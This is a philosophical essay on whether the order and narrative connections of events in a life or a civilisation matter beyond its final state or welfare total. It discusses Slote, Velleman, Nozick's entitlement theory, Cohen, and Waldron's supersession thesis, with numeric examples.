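# Whether the shape of a history matters beyond where it ends

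## What it means for a history to matter beyond its end

The shape of a history is the course it takes over time: whether things get better or worse, in what order, and through which events. Philosophers disagree about whether that course matters in itself. Two lives can end equally well and contain the same amount of happiness, although one improves steadily and the other gets worse before it recovers. Two civilisations can differ in the same way. The debate about single lives goes back to work that the philosopher Michael Slote published in the early 1980s. In *The Shape of History*, Masny applies the question to humanity as a whole and distinguishes it from the older questions of what course history has taken and why. Someone could be certain that humanity has progressed, and know why, and still wonder whether a history of progress is better than a history of decline that contains just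 as much good.

The question arises for humanity's future because its successors may be very unlike people today, either because humanity gradually changes or because other beings replace it. Two such routes could lead to the same final population living equally well. One route could then be better than the other only if something besides the result counts.

### Four views of what makes a history good

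We can divide a history into periods of equal length and give each period a number. For a single life, the number measures momentary welfare, or how well things are going for the person at that time. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, contrasts this with the value of a longer stretch, which people have in mind when they speak of a good year or a good life. For a civilisation, the number measures how good things are overall in that period. Masny counts people's total well-being along with goods such as equality, knowledge, art and biodiversity, but the same puzzle arises for many other lists of goods. The levels in successive periods are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and V is the value of the whole history.

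On the endpoint view, the value of a history depends only on its final state:

V = wₙ

The name resembles Nozick's (1974) term "end-state principle", from *Distributive Justice*, but his term also covers principles for judging a whole series of distributions over time.

On the additive view, the value of a history is the sum of the value in each of its periods:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

If one draws the levels as a curve, with time along the bottom, this sum is the area under it.

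On the shape view, the order in which better and worse periods come makes a difference to the value of the whole:

V = f(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Here f is a function whose result can change when the same levels come in a different order. Strictly, the endpoint formula has that property too, because reordering the levels can change which one comes last. The label is useful only for functions whose result also depends on the earlier periods.

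On the connection view, what matters is how events bear on one another, for instance whether a success was earned or an effort wasted:

V = F(H)

H is the whole history of events, and no list of levels, ordered or not, contains everything in it.

### A worked example

Take four histories of three periods each.

| History | Levels | Last level | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 2, 5, 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Fall | 8, 5, 2 | 2 | 15 |
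| Dip | 5, 2, 8 | 8 | 15 |
| High | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 24 |

Rise, Fall and Dip are permutations of one another, meaning they contain the same periods in different orders. On the endpoint view, Rise, Dip and High are equally good, and Fall is worse. That is hard to accept, because High is better than Rise in two periods and worse in none. Length also makes no difference on this view, so a history with a single period at level 8 would be as good as one with a thousand such periods. On the additive view, Rise, Fall and Dip tie at 15, and High comes first with 24.

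Most examples in the literature compare a rising history with the same history in reverse. Masny compares Improvement, which runs from hardship to flourishing, with Decline, which runs the other way. *The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen 2014) retells Slote's story of two politicians, one who gains political influence after lacking it and one who loses it. Many people judge the rising history better in such cases. If they are right, the additive view is false, because the two histories have equal sums. These cases don't count against the endpoint view, because it also implies that Rise is better than Fall, by 8 to 2.

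The judgments that Rise is better than Fall and that High is better than Rise together rule out both the sum view and the endpoint view in their pure form. They don't establish that the path matters, because a mixture of the two views fits them equally well. Suppose the value of a history is its sum plus its last level, so that the final period counts twice. Then High scores 32, Rise 23 and Fall 17, which is the ranking most people want, but the formula counts only how much good each history contained and where it ended. Dip also scores 23, the same as Rise.

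The comparison between Rise and Dip is the cleanest of the set because they are the only pair with the same end and the same total. Anyone who thinks Rise is better than Dip based on the levels alone has to reject the endpoint view, the additive view and every blend of the two. This judgment is less immediate than the preference for Rise over Fall, and a reader may well be unsure about it.

The shape view has more than one version. One gives later periods more weight. With multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 for the three periods, Rise scores 36, Dip 33 and Fall 24, while High scores 48. Another version depends on the changes between periods. If we subtract half a point from the sum for every point lost from one period to the next, Rise stays at 15, Dip drops to 13.5 and Fall to 12, and High stays at 24. Both versions put Rise above Dip, the first because Dip's low period comes in the middle, where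 it has more weight than it would at the start, and the second because Dip contains a loss. The multipliers and the penalty are arbitrary, and a serious defender of either version would need to explain where they come from.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, distinguishes two principles that the plain additive view combines. The first is that the welfare of a whole life is an additive function of the welfare at individual times. The second is temporal neutrality, the principle that when a good or bad time occurs makes no difference in itself to how much it contributes. Weighting later periods more heavily violates neutrality, but the result is still a kind of sum.

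Shape might matter only as a tie-breaker between histories with equal totals, but its defenders usually think it can also outweigh some difference in totals. Dorsey quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which one life passes through five twenty-year stretches at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another runs through the same levels in reverse. Both sum to 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and the additive view would rank it as the better life. Temkin treats that as a mark against adding. Robert Nozick likewise gives slope a limited weight of its own in a passage of *The Examined Life* (1989), reprinted in his *The Experience Machine*. He holds that most people would accept somewhat less total happiness for a life that slopes upward, though perhaps not if the declining life contained vastly more.

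### The same numbers with different events

A fifth history, Windfall, has the same levels as Rise (2, 5, 8). In Rise, effort in the first two periods produces the final 8, whereas in Windfall that effort comes to nothing and the 8 arrives by luck. In Velleman's version, a politician's years of toil end in either an election victory or a lottery win and early retirement. The politician's welfare improves equally either way, but Velleman thinks the lives may differ in value, because the struggle would prove a good investment if it led to victory and superfluous if the politician won the lottery. *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?* gives a plainer case, in which a lazy person's life improves through unearned good fortune along the same upward line as a life of hard work, but seems worse.

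Rise and Windfall can differ in value only on the connection view. Both end at 8 and sum to 15. They also contain the same welfare levels in the same order, so any function the shape view might use assigns them the same value. Velleman draws the general conclusion that no method of weighting or discounting, however elaborate, can derive the value of a life from amounts of momentary welfare alone, even when they are ordered. The connection view is therefore a separate position from the shape view, not a refinement of it, and a person can hold one without the other.

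The formula F(H) does not specify which relations between events count, in which direction, or by how much, so a theory that consisted only of this formula would rule out almost nothing. Kauppinen and Dorsey both complain that Velleman offers persuasive cases but no general account of which life stories are good ones.

The 8 in the last period of Rise already includes any pride the person takes in having earned it, and something equally good makes up for that pride in Windfall. A defender of the additive view can object that the pride should raise the last period of Rise to a 9, but that would change the example. People may find the stipulation hard to keep in mind, and the harder they find it, the less trust their reactions to the example deserve.

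A more interesting reply is that later success raises the value of earlier years. The first period of Rise might then count as 4 instead of 2, while the first period of Windfall stays at 2, and simple addition would put Rise ahead by 17 to 15. Velleman, by contrast, thinks a person's welfare at a given moment depends only on their circumstances at the time. He observes that nobody says of a man who grew up in poverty that his youth was not so bad after all because his hopes came true at fifty.

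Kauppinen uses "additivism" for the claim that the value of a life is the sum of its momentary values, and "moment internalism" for the claim that momentary value depends only on what the life is like at that moment. Atomism combines the two, and Windfall is a problem for that combination. Hersch and Weltman, who take their definition from Jason Raibley, use "atomism" for theories that explain the welfare of a whole life from the welfare of its moments, treat those moments as self-contained, and ignore the order of episodes. Velleman accepts moment internalism but rejects additivism, while Kauppinen accepts additivism but rejects moment internalism, so he can still agree with Velleman that connections matter. Below, "the additive view" means addition over self-contained periods, because a sum whose terms already reflect the rest of the history is compatible with nearly everything that people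 who think connections matter want to say.

### Why there are two opponents

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Very few consequentialists hold the endpoint view, although people often summarize consequentialism as the doctrine that only the end result counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that the classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, judged an act by the total good minus the total bad in its consequences. Those consequences include everything that follows from the act, so a terrible decade counts in full even if it leads to a happy result. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* applies the same method to humanity. It measures the value of humanity's future as the area under the curve of its value at each moment, assuming that each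 contribution belongs to a particular time. Ord's illustrative curve declines just before it ends, and on this method its final height determines very little of the total value.

Someone who believes that the path matters in itself disagrees both with people who value only the end state and with utilitarians, who add up the value of every day along the way. An argument that succeeds against one view may fail against the other. Utilitarians already agree that the journey counts as well as the destination. Much of what people dislike about a violent or miserable route to a good result is the violence and misery themselves, which the additive view includes in the total. The harder question is whether the path still matters when two histories have equal totals.

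Some consequentialists rank whole worlds against one another without computing a total from the parts, a position the encyclopedia calls holistic consequentialism. They might think a world with a crime and its punishment is better than a world with the crime alone, despite the added pain. They could also consistently rank Rise above Dip or Windfall. The dispute about paths is therefore not the same as the dispute between consequentialists and their critics.

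### Means, evidence and importance in itself

A path can be important without mattering in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake"; extrinsic value is the value a thing has through its relation to something else. The most familiar such relation is being a means to an end. A civilisation that has lost its prosperity may turn bitter and quarrelsome, and the quarrels may make the next century worse. If so, the fall is instrumentally bad. But a means adds no value of its own to the total. The same entry points out that if each thing in a chain is good only because it leads to the next, and the last is good for its own sake, then finding a shorter route that skips some of the links would change nothing of value.

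Being evidence of something good is different from producing it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a medical test. A result showing that the patient is healthy is good news, but it doesn't make the patient healthy. Similarly, a century of improvement can be a reason for optimism about the next century, whether or not improvement is valuable in itself. Someone halfway through a rising history may prefer it because the improvement so far is evidence of a good future.

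The worked example separates the question of whether a history's shape matters from the bitterness a fall may cause and from predictions about what comes next. Any such bitterness has already lowered the later levels, so counting it separately would count it twice. The histories are also complete from first period to last, so there is nothing left to predict. Masny suggests imagining being a god who must choose which of two whole courses of events to set in motion. If Rise still seems better than Dip from that position, the reason has to lie in the history itself.

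Dorsey adds that the shape of a life can have signatory value, meaning that it is a sign of something valuable within that life. The value may then lie in what an upward slope indicates rather than in the slope itself. On the connection view, as Dorsey reconstructs it from Velleman, an upward slope is a good sign because lives that improve tend to be lives in which long projects succeeded and early troubles led to something good. The sign is imperfect, because a person can complete a great achievement early and decline afterwards. Other things being equal, such a life is worse than a rising one if the upward slope is good in itself, but it can be just as good on the connection view.

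## Nozick's distinction between end-state and historical principles

Seventeen years before Velleman's paper on well-being, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point about property. In chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that whether a distribution of goods is just depends on how people came to have them as well as on who has what. He called principles that take this history into account "historical" and those that ignore it "end-state" principles.

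### The entitlement theory

Nozick calls the things people own their holdings. His theory has a principle of acquisition, about how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before, and a principle of transfer, about how ownership may pass from one person to another (by sale or gift, for instance, but not by fraud). If everyone had always followed both principles, three clauses would settle who is entitled to what:

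1. Whoever takes an unowned thing in a way the acquisition principle allows is entitled to it.
2. Whoever receives a thing in a way the transfer principle allows, from a person entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. No one is entitled to anything except through clauses 1 and 2, applied as often as necessary.

This is an inductive definition, with a starting case, a rule for extending it, and a clause that excludes everything else. Suppose Ana carves a bowl from driftwood that nobody owns and sells it to Ben, who gives it to Cara. Ana is entitled to the bowl by clause 1, Ben by clause 2 because Ana was, and Cara by clause 2 because Ben was. If Ben stole the bowl instead, Cara is not entitled to it, even if she didn't know it was stolen. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, so its justice depends on the justice of each holding, not the other way round.

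Because the actual world is full of theft, fraud and enslavement, Nozick adds a principle of rectification for correcting past violations. He lists open questions about it, such as how far back to go and what the descendants of wrongdoers owe, and says he knows of no thorough treatment of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* notes that people can return a goat stolen yesterday without a worked-out theory, but need one to address wrongs from 200 years ago. At the end of the chapter, Nozick suggests that rectification might take the form of rough payments between groups, perhaps guided by some end-state principle. His theory makes justice depend on the past, so where people know too little about the past, they may have to use the kind of principle he rejects.

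### Where the comparison with logic fails

Nozick sums up the theory this way: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He compares this with logical inference. A conclusion reached from true premises by valid steps is true, however many steps there are, and a distribution reached from a just one by any number of legitimate transfers is likewise supposed to be just.

He also points out where the comparison fails. If someone could validly deduce a statement from true premises, the statement is true, even if nobody ever carries out the deduction. But a distribution that could have come about justly may still be unjust. A thief's victims could have given the thief their money as a present, leaving everyone with exactly what they have after the theft, but that doesn't entitle the thief to the money.

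A proof shows that a theorem is true, but the theorem's truth doesn't depend on the proof, and a botched proof can have a true conclusion. On the entitlement theory, by contrast, the steps that led to a holding make the person its owner, rather than being evidence of some further fact about who owns it.

Nozick's own defence of the state fits awkwardly with this. Earlier in the book he describes how a minimal state, one that only protects people's rights, could arise without violating anyone's. No actual state arose that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which aggressors seize a coercive apparatus built through years of murder and plunder, then sincerely convert to libertarianism and use it only to protect rights. The apparatus's legitimacy seems to depend mainly on how it is used now, which suggests that origins matter less for institutions than for property.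 The entry also reports a reply by the philosopher Ralf Bader, who treats the imaginary history as a guide to rectification. He argues that if a just history would have led to a minimal state, justice requires turning larger states into minimal ones.

### Distributions with the same structure

Nozick first criticises what he calls current time-slice principles, which judge a distribution by who has what at a single moment. A utilitarian who prefers the distribution with the greater total, and breaks ties in favour of equality, holds such a principle and needs only a table of holdings to apply it. Under these principles, two distributions are equally just if they have the same profile, even if different people occupy the places in it. Nozick calls such distributions structurally identical. For example, if one person has ten and another has five, swapping their holdings leaves the distribution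 exactly as just as before.

He thinks most people already reject this. They want to know whether prisoners committed the crimes they are in prison for, not only how badly off they are. His second example is the traditional socialist view that workers are entitled to the full product of their labour. Suppose one distribution gives workers that product and gives the owners of capital very little, and a second swaps the two shares. The profile is the same, but no socialist would accept that the second distribution is therefore as just as the first. Nozick agrees with the socialist that earning and producing matter, and disagrees only about which entitlements they create.

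Some socialists would dispute that their complaint takes this form. According to *Self-Ownership, Freedom and Equality*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, the Marxist charge of exploitation seems to need the premise that workers are entitled to what they produce. The reviewer is not wholly convinced by this diagnosis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more vivid case, with three possible distributions of income.

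| Distribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the highest total would choose D2, and an egalitarian would choose D1. But suppose that in D2 A is B's slave and C is the overseer, that in D1 A is enslaved for one week a month, and that only in D3 is A free. These facts matter, and the table leaves them out. But the example supports historical principles less than it seems to, because slavery is a present condition as well as a past wrong. A time-slice principle that counted freedom along with income could rule out D2 regardless of how it came about. The thief is a better example, because the thief and the lucky recipient of presents might be in the same condition now.

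### Why a series of distributions is not yet a history

Nozick considers the obvious repair, which is to look at more than one moment, and says it changes nothing. A structural principle could apply to a sequence of distributions over time and, for example, give someone more now to make up for having had less before. He puts such principles in the same class as time-slice principles, and from then on calls the whole class "end-result" or "end-state" principles.

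Schmidtz (2006), in *Nozick*, illustrates how end-state principles can differ. Two households, the Smiths and the Joneses, do identical factory work on a pay scale that rises with seniority, but the Joneses started three years earlier. Suppose each household earns 10 a year for three years, then 20 a year for three years, and then retires. While both households are working, the Joneses earn twice as much as the Smiths, but each household earns 90 in total. An egalitarian who compares their incomes at one moment during that period finds an injustice, but one who compares their lifetime incomes does not. The lifetime principle is more plausible, but it is still an end-state principle. It would give the same verdict if the Joneses had got their jobs with forged references, because their lifetime income would be the same.

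The point holds for any principle that works from the figures alone. Take two people over two periods:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 |

In one history Ana gives Ben 5 as a present, and in another Ben steals 5 from her. The table is the same for both, so any formula that takes only the table as input must evaluate both the same way, whatever weight it gives to later periods, losses or lifetime totals. Nozick accepts that past distributions reflect some of the information a historical judgment needs, but he says they do so "unrecoverably". The table shows that Ana lost 5 and Ben gained 5, but not whether the 5 was given or stolen.

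Nozick was writing about justice, so applying his test to the value of a life or a civilisation extends it. The extension is useful because it classes the shape view as unhistorical, which many people would not expect. The shape view uses every period and the order in which they come, but its formula, V = f(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), depends only on the figures for those periods. A formula that rewards a rising curve is therefore unhistorical in Nozick's sense, and so is the weight he later gave to an upward slope of happiness in *The Examined Life*. Only the connection view, V = F(H), needs the events themselves. Rise and Windfall, the histories in which the same final success comes from effort or from luck, differ in the same way as the gift and the theft.

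Structural identity is easily confused with permutation. Two distributions are structurally identical if swapping the people in one produces the other, whereas two histories are permutations of each other if swapping the periods in one produces the other.

### Patterns and Wilt Chamberlain

A principle can depend on information that a table of holdings doesn't contain without being historical. Nozick's example is distribution according to IQ, which requires knowing everyone's score but not what anyone has done. He calls a principle patterned if it requires shares to vary with some natural characteristic, such as IQ, need or moral merit, or with a weighted combination of them. Only some patterned principles are historical.

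| Principle | Depends on past actions? | Patterned? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes now | No | Yes, in a broad sense |
| Equal lifetime incomes | No | Yes, in a broad sense |
| Shares according to IQ | No | Yes |
| Shares according to moral merit | Yes | Yes |
| Entitlement theory | Yes | No |

The entitlement theory is unpatterned because people come to own things in many ways. Some earn wages, while others inherit, receive gifts or win at gambling, and no single characteristic explains the resulting shares.

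Nozick's example of Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, shows what such a theory permits. The example begins with whichever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents of their ticket price directly to Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and nobody else's share has changed. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. Keeping to the original pattern would require constant interference, either to stop such payments or to take back the proceeds.

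The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the political philosopher John Rawls's answer. On his theory, justice applies to the basic rules of a society and to the lifetime incomes they produce. If everyone knows in advance that the tax on a windfall is 70%, then Chamberlain was never entitled to the whole $250,000, and collecting the tax doesn't interfere with anything that was his. The encyclopedia suggests that Nozick could reply that maintaining the pattern would require unpredictable changes to the rules as the economy changed. That reply has some force against frequent changes, but little against a stable tax.

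### Cohen's objection to just steps

Cohen (2009), in *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, gives a counterexample to the sentence about just steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill from one person's kitchen into a neighbour's, and the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one he lost long ago. The original situation was just and nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour doesn't own the pin. If a just step is any step free of injustice, just steps can lead to an unjust result.

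The encyclopedia replies that Nozick would not count these steps as just, because the second clause of his definition requires a transfer of a kind that passes on ownership, and an accident followed by a mistake is not one. This answers the example, but it makes the slogan less informative. If a step counts as just only when it passes on a valid title, it is close to true by definition that just steps preserve justice. To be informative, the slogan needs a list of the steps that pass on a valid title, and Nozick didn't supply one. The encyclopedia accepts that Cohen's example exposes this gap and says that Nozick relied on his readers' intuitions to fill it.

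Even without accidents, many voluntary sales, each harmless, could together leave a few people with so much wealth that they have power over everyone else, including people who took no part in the sales. Third parties keep their shares, as Nozick says, but how well a person can live on a share also depends on what other people own.

Nozick partly allows for this. He borrows a condition, or proviso, from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, under which people can demand compensation if others' acquisitions leave them worse off on balance. The baseline is low: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it is something like how well off a person would have been if all natural resources had remained in common. Even so, the proviso means that how people fare as a result matters somewhat, as well as whether each step was correct.

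### Can a later change cancel an old injustice?

If circumstances can limit property that people acquired fairly, they may also make legitimate property that people acquired unfairly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron first argued for this in 1992. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) restates the argument with an example in which several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole.

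In the first version, the groups acquired their waterholes fairly and there is enough water for everyone. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except group G's. G may no longer keep its neighbours, group F, away from the waterhole, despite having acquired it fairly. In the second version, F unjustly starts using G's waterhole by force, out of greed, while its own is still full. Later the same drought comes, and F needs G's water to survive. Justice now requires that F be allowed to use the waterhole, so Waldron says that the original injustice has been superseded.

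Waldron thinks a believer in historical entitlement can deny this possibility only by making justice completely insensitive to circumstances. If scarcity affects what counts as a fair acquisition, it also affects what counts as an unfair incursion, and therefore whether an occupation that began unfairly is still unfair. He emphasises that the passage of time alone does not make such an occupation fair. In a further version of the example, the change in circumstances results partly from the injustice. F's invasion has left its children too far from any other water to survive the journey, and the children have done nothing wrong.

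Waldron's real case is New Zealand, where his own ancestors settled. An official tribunal found that the British had acted unconscionably in acquiring 34 million acres from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for a little over £14,750. Since 1840 the country's population has grown about twentyfold, and farming and technology have changed radically. Waldron thinks apologies and at least symbolic compensation may still be due, but he rejects simply returning the land to its original owners as if their title had continued unchanged.

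Critics object that this rewards anyone who can hold on to stolen land for long enough. Waldron replies that people should still prevent an injustice, and reverse it while it is still unjust. But once circumstances have changed, he argues, trying to deter future wrongdoers by refusing to do what justice now requires would be like hanging an innocent person to deter crime. This is a good reply if the argument is about what justice requires, but it is less reassuring to people who are losing their land now. Waldron admits that the prospect may add to their despair.

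Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. Truccone, in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, reports an argument by Daniel Loewe that is closer to Waldron's view. Loewe argues that the legitimate expectations of present citizens should take precedence over historical claims to the return of territory.

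Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, accepts much of Waldron's argument but distinguishes restitution from reparation. Restitution returns the thing taken, while reparation makes amends in other ways, such as payment or apology. A thief who destroys a stolen bicycle can't return it but still owes the owner something. Similarly, a drought may give F the right to stay at the waterhole without cancelling what F owes for its earlier intrusion. Waldron has since accepted that supersession comes in degrees and doesn't cancel the compensation owed for the original wrong.

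Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, thinks Harrison's defence is wrong to base claims to redress on injury. Injury usually means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. But people born generations after an injustice might never have existed without it, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. Lambrecht proposes that a claim to redress depends on having been wronged, whether or not the wrong caused an injury. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man breaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away. The owner never finds out and is no worse off, but the man has still wronged the owner. The proposal avoids the problem about injury, but its defenders still have to explain how an act can wrong someone who was not yet born.

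In both waterhole cases, F may drink after the drought, so the past makes no difference to who may use the water. But F owes G something only in the second case, so the past still affects what F owes. Supersession therefore limits the role of history in settling present claims without removing it.

### From justice to the value of a history

Even if a claim to stolen land lapses, the theft remains part of the history. Someone comparing whole histories from outside, as in Masny's thought experiment about a god, would still have to decide whether the theft makes the history worse apart from the harm it did. Nozick's theory doesn't answer that question, because it is about justice, not goodness. He treats rights as limits on what people may do to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these limits apply even when crossing them would bring about something very valuable.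 Stealing from a miser to pay for a child's operation might be unjust and still make the world better.

Drawing a conclusion about value requires the further premise that injustice makes a history worse in itself. Waldron cites the economist Amartya Sen for roughly this view, that respect for rights is among the things that make outcomes good. The premise is plausible, but it changes how rights work. If injustice is one bad thing among others, committing one injustice to prevent two could be an improvement, and Nozick's limits are meant to rule out that reasoning.

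His argument does remove one objection to the connection view, that two histories can't differ in value if everyone in them is equally well off at every time. In the thief example, two histories match in every figure but differ in justice. A sceptic would therefore need some reason to think that goodness, unlike justice, depends on the figures alone.

The entitlement theory is much less helpful for judging which histories are better. It sorts holdings into just and unjust, but provides no way to compare histories that contain no injustice. A civilisation could run down everything it had inherited through legitimate sales and gifts, and on Nozick's principles its decline might involve no injustice. Similarly, a gradual transformation of humanity would not be good merely because every step was permissible.

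The theory also does not support the judgment that Rise is better than Windfall. Nozick lists gambling winnings alongside wages and gifts as ordinary sources of legitimate holdings, so a lottery winner is as entitled to a fortune as someone who worked for it for decades. People who think earned success makes a history better are relying on something closer to desert, which Nozick classifies as historical but patterned.

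## Velleman's argument that the order of events in a life matters

Success that a person has worked for seems better for that person than success that comes by luck, and desert alone doesn't explain why. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that how well a life goes for the person living it depends on the relations between events as well as on how well each moment goes. His first examples concern only the order of good and bad times, while later ones keep the welfare levels and their order the same and change only the events.

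### Two lives with equal sums

In one of the two lives Velleman compares, a deprived childhood and troubled youth are followed by setbacks in early adulthood, then success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, but disasters in midlife lead to a miserable old age. Each moment in one life can be matched with an equally good moment in the other, so total well-being is the same. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life better, meaning a better life to live rather than a better subject for a book.

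His argument doesn't require most people to be right about this. It has two premises:

1. If the value of a life were the sum of its momentary welfare, nobody could have a good reason to prefer, for their own sake, one of two lives with equal sums.
2. People can have a good reason to prefer the improving life.

It follows that the value of a life is not the sum. The second premise is weaker than the claim that improvement is better than decline, and the argument would work equally well with other preferences. In a note, Velleman mentions a preference for great joys and sorrows over steady contentment, and the opposite preference. The additive view rules out all of these in advance. An additive theorist can still deny the second premise, because a preference that looks reasonable may rest on a mistake. Several critics have tried to identify the mistake.

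Velleman credits a further argument, about people partway through their lives, to the philosopher Connie Rosati. If welfare simply adds up, every good year raises the lowest total the life could still reach, and every bad year lowers the highest. Suppose each year of an eighty-year life scores between −10 and 10. After fifteen years at 5, the final total must lie between −575 and 725. After fifteen years at −5, it must lie between −725 and 575. The happy childhood therefore makes both limits 150 points higher than the unhappy one does, whatever happens later.

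Velleman says that readers who have finished the early chapters of a biography know how well the subject's childhood went, but don't treat it as a credit or debit that limits how good the life could turn out to be. Rosati pointed out an apparent exception. People sometimes regret starting a career or a relationship too late, as if the delay had permanently deprived them of something. Velleman replies that they regret the late start on what became the main theme of their lives, not how happy they were beforehand.

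This argument is less persuasive than the first. In the example above, an unhappy childhood still leaves a range of 1,300 points open, so an additive theorist can agree that the early years determine very little. Many people also think that fifteen years of suffering make a life worse, even if it turns out well.

### Slote's two politicians

Slote had already compared two lives to argue against the additive view. One politician spends years out of power, gains office late, does much good and dies at a decent age while still in power. The other reaches the same office young and also achieves much, but soon loses power and never regains it. Slote thinks most people would call the first politician more fortunate, and he concludes that they give more weight to goods that come late in life. The multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 in the worked example are a simple version of this weighting.

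Velleman notes that this is ambiguous. It could mean that holding office brings a person more welfare at fifty-five than at thirty-five, in which case an ordinary sum already includes the difference. Slote disagrees with the additive view only if he means that equal amounts of momentary welfare count for more when they come later, so Velleman reads him that way.

He then tests whether timing alone matters. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about the rest of their life and must choose whether ten years of success will come in their thirties or their fifties. The politician must not know their present age either, because people tend to care more about the future than the past, and a forty-five-year-old might choose the later decade for that reason. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent, and would form a strong preference only after learning that the later success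 would complete a long climb while the earlier one would come just before a collapse. If he is right, people care about when a success comes only because of where it falls in a trend.

More recently, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has also doubted that timing is irrelevant. As the London Review of Books' *One Life to Lead* explains, he rejects a detached neutrality among all the points in a life. But Scheffler starts from the difference between people's attitudes to the past and to the future. These attitudes shift as time passes, whereas a person could hold Slote's preference for late over early unchanged from youth to old age.

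Slote also thinks that the prime of life counts for more than childhood or old age. Kauppinen calls that kind of view ad hoc and objects that it can't explain why people prefer improvement within much shorter periods. Velleman explains the special attention people give to middle age differently. Almost any childhood could be the start of a good life, because later events can still determine what it led to. By middle age much of the story is fixed, and only a few ways of continuing it would make the life a good one. People therefore plan those years more carefully, but the years themselves don't count for more.

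### Efforts that pay off and efforts that come to nothing

People commonly think it is important to learn something from a misfortune, which is puzzling on the additive view. Suppose two people suffer the same tragedy. One learns something valuable from it, and the other learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. If both are equally well off at every moment, their lives have the same total. On this view, someone whose friends urged them to learn from the tragedy could reasonably answer that they would rather read a book.

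Velleman argues that learning a lesson from a misfortune changes what the misfortune means in the person's life. It hurt just as much at the time, but it has now contributed to the person's progress. The later good redeems the misfortune in this life, but only compensates for it in the encyclopedia life. The misfortune's usefulness can't explain this difference, because a means adds no value of its own.

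Velleman argues that simpler explanations don't fully account for why people want to learn from their misfortunes. People value what they learn from freak accidents and from mistakes they will never have another chance to make, so the chance that the same thing could happen again can't be their only reason. If they only wanted peace of mind, forgetting the misfortune or any equally pleasant distraction would serve just as well.

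Velleman's marriage example is closer to ordinary life. In one life, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows immediately. In the other, the relationship matures after the ten unhappy years and the person becomes happy with the same spouse. The person is equally well off from day to day in both lives, but sees the unhappy years as wasted in the first and as the foundation of later happiness in the second. Kauppinen also assumes that the person is right about this, so the lives differ in what happened and not only in the person's attitude. Velleman thinks the life with one marriage may be better, but that the divorce would spoil the other life less if the person had learned from the first marriage how to succeed in the second.

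Someone could object that the life with one marriage satisfies more desires, since the person wanted that marriage to work. Velleman tests this by adding an equally strong desire to start again with someone else, which the person has throughout the unhappy years but doesn't act on. Each life now fulfils one desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the life in which the first marriage recovers, and he concludes that fulfilling a desire may matter more if the person has struggled for it. Readers who don't share this preference have little reason to accept the conclusion, because the example is his only support for it.

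### Second-order goods

The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse in these examples. The first is that a person's welfare depends on how the parts of their life relate to one another as well as on how well off they are at particular moments. The second is that the relations that matter are narrative ones. The third is that the contribution these relations make to welfare doesn't reduce to that of anything else. Slote's weighting of later goods gives order a role without relying on narrative. Someone could also accept the first two claims and reject the third, for instance by holding that a good life story matters only because it contains achievements.

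Velleman discusses reduction in a narrower sense: whether the value of a life reduces to amounts of momentary welfare. He calls the value of a life a second-order good, meaning a valuable fact about other goods. Some second-order goods add no value. When a person gains something good, the fact that they gained it can't have extra value of its own. If it did, the fact that they gained that extra value would have yet more value, and so on without end. Other second-order goods do add value, and Velleman uses the distribution of benefits in a society to show two ways this can happen.

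| Kind of second-order good | What determines its value | Example for a society | Matching view of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible | The total of the benefits | The largest total | Additive view |
| Weakly irreducible | The size and arrangement of the benefits | Equal shares | Shape view |
| Strongly irreducible | The benefits and what people did | Shares that people deserve | Connection view |

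The distinction between weak and strong irreducibility is almost the same as Nozick's earlier distinction between end-state and historical principles. Both depend on whether a table of amounts contains everything needed for the judgment.

Slote's view makes the value of a life weakly irreducible. So does the view of the philosophers John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter, who thought it obvious that two lives of equal length, with the same welfare at every moment, must be equally good. Velleman replies that the lives may differ in value if later good fortune redeems the suffering in one but not in the other.

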